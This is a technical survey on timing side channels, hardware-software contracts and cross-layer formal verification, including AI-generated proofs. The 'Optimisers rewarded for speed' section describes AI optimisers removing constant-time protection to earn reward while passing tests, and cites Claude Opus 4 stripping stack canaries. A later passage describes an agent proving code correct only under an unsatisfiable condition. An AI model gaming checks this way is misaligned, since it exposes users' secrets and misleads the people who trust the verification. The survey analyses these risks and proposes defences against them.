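Even perfectly compiled code is constant-time only if the processor's speed depends on nothing except the listed branches and addresses. The instruction set usually doesn't specify timing, so processor designers can add shortcuts that depend on the data.

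Spectre, disclosed in 2018, exploits speculative execution. When a processor reaches a branch before it has calculated the condition, it predicts the outcome and continues. If the prediction was wrong, it discards the results, as the instruction set requires. But the discarded instructions may have brought data into the cache, the processor's small, fast memory, and timing later memory accesses can reveal which data. A program can therefore leak a secret through instructions that, according to the instruction set, never ran. Ordinary constant-time analysis doesn't cover those instructions.

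*Opening Pandora's Box* (2021) examined other shortcuts that processor designers had proposed. One of them, the silent store, skips a write to memory if the new value is the same as the old one. Memory ends up the same either way, but the timing can reveal whether the two values were equal. Similarly, the clock-gating rewrite `if (q != d) q <= d` passes an equivalence check, but the chip's power use may reveal whether the value changed.

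GoFetch (2024) showed that such a shortcut can expose real keys. To save time, some Apple processors look for values in memory that resemble addresses and fetch the data at those addresses in advance. A constant-time program never uses a secret as an address, but the processor may do so if the secret, or a value calculated from it, looks like one. The researchers recovered keys from several constant-time programs, including an implementation of Kyber.

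Some processors have a mode that turns off data-dependent timing, called DIT on ARM and DOIT on Intel. On Apple's M3, but not the M1 or M2, DIT disables the prefetching that GoFetch exploits. Trail of Bits left both modes out of its first version because not all processors support them and turning them on can require operating-system privileges.

In 2021 Marco Guarnieri and others proposed hardware-software contracts, which state what a processor may leak. For a program p and a starting state a, let contract(p, a) list everything that the contract allows to leak, and let seen(p, a) be what an attacker can actually observe. The processor satisfies the contract if, for every program and any two starting states a and b,

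contract(p, a) = contract(p, b) implies seen(p, a) = seen(p, b).

The programmer or compiler then has to show that contract(p, a) equals contract(p, b) whenever a and b differ only in their secrets. Neither side needs to know how the other does its part.

A contract can divide the work between the processor and the software in different ways. If it lists only the branches and addresses of normal execution, ordinary constant-time code is safe, but the processor must prevent speculation from leaking anything more. If it also lists what happens after wrong guesses, the processor can speculate more freely, but the software needs extra protection. Compilers can destroy that protection too. *Preservation of Speculative Constant time by Compilation* gives examples of programs that resist Spectre in source form but become vulnerable when GCC or Jasmin compiles them.

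### Optimisers rewarded for speed

An AI optimiser that aims only for speed and correct results has an incentive to remove constant-time protection. For example, a program may check a message's 16-byte authentication code against the correct code. A constant-time version compares all 16 bytes before answering, while a faster version stops at the first difference. If the incoming code is random, the first byte almost always differs, so the faster version makes about one comparison instead of 16. But its running time reveals how many leading bytes were correct, which can help an attacker find the rest.

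Both versions give the same answer for every input. The faster one would pass Wei and colleagues' tests and earn a higher reward. A proof of equality in Lean, like those Ye and colleagues require, would also succeed.

The experiments on AI optimisers in earlier sections measured speed and correctness, so they do not show how often such systems make this kind of change. The closest evidence is that Claude Opus 4 removed stack canaries in Wei and colleagues' tests, but those contest programs had no secrets to protect, so we cannot use this result to predict what would happen with cryptographic code.

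Developers could add a leak test to the reward. The harness would run each candidate with several keys, as Schneider and colleagues did, and score it zero if the branches or addresses differed. This would catch the early exit in the example, but an optimiser could still introduce a leak that appears only with untested keys. To rule that out, the harness would have to require a proof that the branches and addresses are the same for every pair of keys.

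A simpler option is to limit what the optimiser can write. CryptOpt can only make changes that add no branches, so its search for faster code cannot introduce a secret-dependent branch.

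## Proofs that reach across the layers

Verified software tends to fail where it meets unverified software. Three research projects, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, produced distributed systems with machine-checked proofs. A distributed system runs on several computers that coordinate by sending messages. In 2017 Pedro Fonseca and colleagues tested these systems, read their code and found 16 bugs.

| Where the fault was | Bugs |
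|---|---|
| The "shim", unproved code that connects the proved part to the network and the disk | 11 |
| The specification | 3 |
| The verification tools | 2 |
| The proved protocols | 0 |

Most of the shim bugs violated an assumption the proofs made about the outside world. Chapar's proof, for example, assumed that the network never delivers a message twice. But the shim sent messages over UDP, an internet protocol that can deliver duplicates, and a duplicate could make the stored data inconsistent. In Verdi, a client could write a request so that the server read an extra command in it. One of the tool bugs was in IronFleet's build system, which could report a successful verification when the solver had crashed.

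The tests that Fonseca and colleagues built for these edges could detect 13 of the 16 bugs. An optimiser adds new assumptions at the same edges, possibly faster than anyone writes tests for them. The alternative is to extend the proof across the edges.

### Putting the assumption into the program

The cheapest way to do this is the guarded function that Ye and colleagues propose, which runs the fast version g when its condition P holds and the original f otherwise. It can replace f anywhere without disturbing another proof, but testing P takes time. If the test takes time c, the two functions take times t_f and t_g, and a share q of calls satisfies P, the guarded function saves time only when

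c < q × (t_f − t_g).

Suppose f takes 100 nanoseconds, g takes 40 and the test takes 10. If 90% of calls satisfy P, the average falls to 10 + 36 + 10 = 56 nanoseconds. If only 10% do, it rises to 10 + 4 + 90 = 104.

Some assumptions can be tested quickly. The vector loops that GPT-4 wrote for LLM-Vectorizer were correct only if their arrays did not overlap. Two comparisons of the arrays' start and end addresses are enough to check this, however long the loop is, and LLVM's own vectoriser already inserts such checks. Other tests take more time than the optimisation saves. Binary search finds an item in a sorted list of a million in about 20 steps, but checking that the list is sorted takes 999,999 comparisons.

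In that case the callers can guarantee P instead. In Lean, a function can require a proof of P as an extra argument, and a call without one will not compile. The program then spends no time on the test, but everyone who writes a new call has to prove P for it.

Nobody can test an assumption about the future, such as "no other thread will change this variable before I have finished" or "the next version of the sort will also keep ties in order". A contract is the only option for such assumptions. Ye and colleagues describe guarded functions as a possibility but did not measure them separately. Some of their 92 faster functions do have a similar internal structure, with a fast path for common inputs.

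### Proving the finished binary

Engineers can state only the assumptions they know about. They can instead wait until the optimiser has finished, then prove a property of the machine code it produced. The proof can use any fact about the compiled program, including facts about code that used to be in separate modules, so it doesn't matter which boundaries the optimiser crossed.

Thomas Sewell and others produced an early cross-layer proof when they verified seL4's machine code. An existing proof showed that the kernel's C code refines its specification. Sewell and colleagues used the same definition of C to prove that the ARM code refines the C code, so the two results fit together exactly and GCC no longer had to be trusted. seL4's proofs still relied on assumptions about handwritten assembly, boot code and hardware.

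In October 2026 the AI company Anthropic and the verification company Theorem applied proofs about machine code on a much larger scale. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how the company's model Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries and found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years. The libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that fuzzes open-source software, running it on a huge number of generated inputs to test it. A small program, called the entry point, passes each input to the library. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), Claude proved that 239 of these entry points exit normally, without a crash, memory error or failed assertion, on every input smaller than 64 MB.

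The proofs in *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs to Verify 123 Open Source* (Smith, 2026) average about 750,000 lines for each entry point. They don't establish that the output is right. A decompressor that returned an empty file for every input would pass, as long as it exited normally. The proofs also may not cover every use of a library, because another program may call it in ways that its fuzz test never does.

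The proofs apply to a model of Linux on a RISC-V processor, with the libraries linked to musl, a small version of the standard C library. Anthropic acknowledges that "most people run these libraries on x86 or ARM", and usually with glibc, the larger C library of most Linux systems. Even if the source code is the same, the compiler produces different machine code for a different processor, so the theorem doesn't apply to the x86 binary.

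Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, shows how much harder the common case is. Before a plain C program reaches its first line, glibc on x86 typically runs about ten times as many distinct instructions as musl on RISC-V. Part of the difference comes from optimisation, because glibc checks the processor at startup and chooses the fastest version of each basic routine for it. For `strcmp`, which compares two pieces of text, the version glibc chose on the test machine has 316 instructions and 45 jumps, while musl's RISC-V version has 14 instructions and 4 jumps.

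Zellic, a security company, and its partner V12 used Lean to prove a property of a complete run of one x86 program, from the moment Linux starts it until it exits. The theorem assumes the exact processor model of the development machine, because glibc could choose different routines on another model. It also assumes that Linux never refuses a request for memory and that nothing outside interferes with the program. It allows the program to crash during start-up, as long as it does nothing forbidden before then. The framework handles only single-threaded programs that include their own copy of the libraries.

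A proof about a binary can also establish high-level properties. In *AlphaProof Code*, Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026) used AI agents to prove security properties of the unmodified ARM machine code of the library behind the Signal messaging app. The properties include forward secrecy, which means someone who steals today's keys still cannot read earlier messages. The proofs are about 6.5 million lines long and depend on about 26,000 lines of specifications and processor model that people must trust.

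### One proof from the application to the chip

A binary proof stops at the instruction set and assumes that the processor behaves as its manual, or a formal version of it, describes. To go further, researchers have to prove the processor correct as well, and only a few small systems have such proofs.

In 2019 Andreas Lööw, Magnus Myreen and others joined the verified compiler for CakeML, a functional programming language, to a verified processor called Silver. They proved that a compiled program behaves as its source code requires when it runs on Silver's circuit, which is described in the hardware language Verilog. They designed a simple instruction set for Silver. A program's input is already in memory when the program starts.

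In 2021, Andres Erbsen, Samuel Gruetter and others built a light switch controlled by real network input. Its application, device driver, compiler and processor, which uses the standard RISC-V instruction set, are all defined in Coq. They proved, in a single theorem covering all four, that the signals on the processor's wires always fit the specification, whatever arrives on its input wires. In that specification, a valid message switches the light.

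Neither the programming language nor the instruction set appears in the theorem. Both were contracts inside the proof, each with a proof on either side. If the compiler's developers and the processor's designers had interpreted the instruction set differently, the two proofs would not have fit together. An error in the definition of the instruction set, like the one in CompCert's description of the PowerPC, therefore cannot make the final theorem misleading.

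This method also allows a shortcut in one layer that depends on another. The processor keeps a copy of the program's instructions to fetch them quickly, and it does not update the copy when the program writes to memory. A program that overwrote its own instructions could therefore run the old ones. In the contract, Erbsen and colleagues forbid a program to run instructions from an address it has written to. They then had to prove on the software side that the compiled program never does so, and the processor could keep its simple design.

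The main drawback is that every layer must have a proof. The light switch therefore cannot use GCC or a commercial processor, and its layers lack most of the optimisations that make those fast. The theorem still depends on the tools that turn the circuit description into a working chip, and on the chip's physics.

### Crossing the boundary in small steps

Erbsen and colleagues chose their boundaries first and then proved both sides. An optimiser may gain more by changing the software and the chip together, but that leaves no fixed contract between them to prove either one against. *Learning to Formulate* describes Formulaic, a system that handles this by moving from a mathematical task down to the chip in small steps, each with its own proof.

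At each step an AI agent writes a template, which is a family of designs with a condition under which they are correct. A verifier proves the condition sufficient for the whole family, and a mathematical solver then searches the family for the fastest design. The solver's search constraints must imply the proof's precondition:

constraints(x) ⇒ precondition(x).

The proof already covers any design x the solver chooses. The checker only has to confirm that each choice obeys the constraints, which takes about 25 milliseconds for the template described below.

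The template is for multiplying two large matrices on a GPU. The threads copy small pieces of the matrices, called tiles, into fast memory, multiply them and add the results to a running total. The fast memory has S slots for tiles, which the threads use in rotation. In phase p, the threads do the following:

1. They load tile p + P, so that it is ready when they need it. P is the prefetch distance.
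2. They wait at a barrier until every thread has arrived.
3. They compute with tile p.
4. If β is 1, they wait at a second, trailing barrier. If β is 0, they go straight to the next phase.

The danger is in the first step. Tile p + P goes into the slot that last held tile p + P − S, and a slow group of threads may not have finished with that tile. Suppose there is no trailing barrier and the fastest group has just begun phase p. The last barrier it passed was in the middle of phase p − 1. Every other group had reached that barrier too, so all of them have finished phase p − 2, but some may still be computing phase p − 1. The old tile must therefore belong to phase p − 2 or earlier:

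p + P − S ≤ p − 2, so P ≤ S − 2.

With a trailing barrier, every group has finished phase p − 1, and the limit rises to P ≤ S − 1. One rule covers both cases:

P ≤ S − 2 + β.

With three slots, a prefetch distance of 1 is safe without the trailing barrier, but a distance of 2 needs it. The table uses phase 5 to show why.

| Prefetch distance | Tile to load | Tile it overwrites | Without trailing barrier | With trailing barrier |
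|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 3 | Safe, since every group has finished phase 3 | Safe |
| 2 | 7 | 4 | Unsafe, since a slow group may still be using tile 4 | Safe |

The solver uses this rule to limit its search, and the verifier uses it as the precondition of the proof. If the rule is too strict, the solver misses good designs. When the researchers required the trailing barrier in every design, the estimated running time rose by 1.34% for one of three matrix shapes and did not change for the other two. If the rule is too loose, the solver exploits the mistake. When the limit was P ≤ S − 1 even without the barrier, the solver chose an unsafe design for all three shapes because two slots take less memory than three. The verifier rejected the design and gave an example in which a slow group multiplies a number from tile 2 of one matrix by a number from tile 4 of the other.

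Slot rotation is one step in a chain of five, which begins by splitting a long sum into parts and ends by assigning each memory access to a physical memory bank and queue. Each step needs a proof that its finer operations refine the coarser ones above. The proofs combine only if each assumption that one level makes about its surroundings is either guaranteed by the level below or declared as an assumption of the final result. When a design changes, the system keeps every proof that does not depend on the change. Reusing these proofs cut solver queries for the whole chain from 92 to 27 and made checking 2.51 times as fast. When an agent edited an existing program, more of the old proofs no longer applied, and checking was only 1.25 times as fast.

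### What joint design gained, and what was proved

The researchers measured the gain from changing both the software and the chip by simulating Ventus, an open-source GPU design, running a small language model. They kept the chip's area below a fixed limit. The figures give the number of clock cycles in the worst of several scenarios, compared with the original software on the original chip.

| What the solver could change | Cycles |
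|---|---|
| Software only | 0.934 |
| Chip only | 0.454 |
| Both | 0.428 |

Designing the chip and software together gave 2.18 times the speed of new software alone. Most of that gain came from the chip, since joint design was only about 6% faster than a new chip with the old software. The figures for longer texts are extrapolated from simulations of shorter ones.

A separate simulation gives a clearer example of a gain that neither a software engineer nor a chip designer could make alone. A large tile of 64 by 64 numbers needs 173 registers and runs slower than smaller tiles on the original chip, so a software engineer would not choose it. A chip designer would see no reason to add registers, because the smaller tiles cannot use them. When the solver could change the tile, the registers, the cache and the shape of the chip's operations together, the large tile became part of a design 2.93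 times as fast as that study's starting point.

Such designs can fit their workload very closely. Chips the solver chose for one model took 3 to 5.6 times as many cycles as the original chip on two other models.

The parts of Formulaic have different kinds of evidence behind them.

| Part | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Every product enters the right sum exactly once | Proof for matrices of any size, ignoring rounding |
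| The rule for refilling slots | Proof for two groups of threads and five phases |
| The five-step chain | Proofs on small models |
| Kernels that ran on an Nvidia GB10 | Numerical tests |
| Speeds of the new Ventus designs | Simulation, partly extrapolated |

The researchers wrote the proved template by hand, whereas an agent wrote the kernels that ran on the Nvidia chip. No single design in the study was written by an agent, proved correct and also run on real hardware. This gap matters because one of the tested kernels, which replaced part of a language model, passed its checks on a group of four layers but failed when the researchers used it in all 40.

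### What remains hard when proofs are cheap

All these methods need more proofs than checking one part at a time, and some need new ones whenever a neighbouring part changes.

| Method | What a change in a neighbouring part requires |
|---|---|
| Test the assumption while the program runs | No new proof, though more calls may take the slow path |
| Make callers guarantee the assumption | A new proof for each changed caller |
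| Prove the finished binary | A new or repaired proof for the new binary |
| Prove the whole stack | A new proof of the changed layer, and of its neighbour too if their contract changed |
| Cross the boundary in small steps | New proofs for the steps that depend on the change |

Most of these methods were impractical for software that changes every week when experts had to write every proof by hand. In *Prediction*, Kleppmann (2025) argues that AI will remove this obstacle. If a language model writes nonsense, it does no harm, because the proof checker rejects it and the model tries again. Kleppmann would prefer AI-written code with a proof to handwritten code without one. In June 2026 the AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving argued for verifying compilers and chips in particular. They are good targets once proofs are easy to produce, since many programs share one definition of C or of an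 instruction set, and people have already spent years finding the mistakes in that definition.

Others think the difficulty has only moved. In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue that specifications and models are now the bottleneck. A proof shows that a theorem follows from definitions, but it cannot show that the definitions match the program or that the theorem is what people wanted. Tolmach and Klaus write for Runtime Verification, which sells verification services and so has a commercial interest in the question. Kleppmann also expects the challenge to shift to writing the right specification.

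Tolmach and Klaus give examples of both kinds of mismatch. In one benchmark, researchers asked Claude for a formal model of Etcd, a widely used distributed database, and it returned roughly the model printed in the paper that first described Etcd's protocol. The model passed every check but bore little resemblance to Etcd's code. The best AI systems' models in that benchmark were almost always grammatical but matched the real code only about 46% of the time.

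In another example, an AI system had to translate a faulty piece of school algebra into Lean. It said that if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51, when the right answer is 9 × 5 = 45. The system declared x to be a natural number, but no natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5. Anything follows from an impossible assumption, so Lean would accept a proof that the answer is 51. The same problem can arise in optimised code when an agent proves its fast function correct under a condition P that no input satisfies. The proof is valid, but if the code tests for P first, the function never runs. If the agent drops that test and declares that callers guarantee P, the function runs on inputs for which nothing has been proved.

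These objections apply to some methods more than others. The model of etcd failed because an AI system wrote it from its own reading of the code. A proof about a binary starts from the bytes that run, so it needs only a model of the processor and the operating system, which all binaries can share. And when the old program is the specification, as in Ye and colleagues' work, nobody has to write a new one. Proofs that are easy to produce are therefore most useful when the optimiser keeps an existing boundary and changes only what is behind it. When it moves the boundary, as Formulaic does between software and chip, someone has to decide on the new contract.

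Even a good specification takes time to read. Someone reading 200 lines an hour would need 130 hours, or over three working weeks, to read the 26,000 trusted lines behind the Signal proofs. Reading the 6.5 million lines of proof at the same rate would take 16 working years.

A compression library called lean-zip gave both sides some evidence. Ten AI agents wrote it in Lean without human help and proved it correct. Its central theorem says that for any data smaller than 1 GB,

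decompress(compress(data)) = data.

On its own, this theorem would also hold for a program that left the data unchanged. The other proofs cover parts of the compression method. In *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, kirancodes removed the theorems and documentation to hide that the code was verified, then had a Claude agent attack what was left. Sixteen fuzzers ran the program more than 105 million times over about 19 hours. They found no memory errors in the Lean code, but they found two bugs in code the proofs didn't cover.

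One bug was in lean-zip's code for reading ZIP archives, about which nobody had proved anything. An archive records the size of its contents, and lean-zip used that number without checking it. A 156-byte archive that listed its contents as several exabytes (billions of gigabytes) made the program run out of memory and crash. The ordinary `unzip` program avoids this by comparing the recorded size with the size of the file.

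The more serious bug was underneath the proofs, in Lean's runtime, the C++ code that supports every compiled Lean program. To store n bytes, the runtime allocates n + 24 bytes. It adds these numbers in 64 bits, so if n is the largest possible value, 2⁶⁴ − 1, the total wraps around to 23. The runtime then allocates only 23 bytes, and the program may write far more data than fits there. A small ZIP file could trigger the bug. kirancodes found it in every version of Lean 4 up to April 2026 and reported it, and a fix was awaiting approval at the time of writing.

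The theorem about compression is still true, because it describes lean-zip's Lean code and not the runtime. Ye and colleagues' faster functions depend on the same kind of runtime, so a proof that two Lean functions are equal would not have exposed the bug either. A proof about the finished binary would have had to account for the bug, because the binary contains the runtime's machine code. Such a proof would also be much longer, since it would have to cover memory management and other details that Lean programmers never see.
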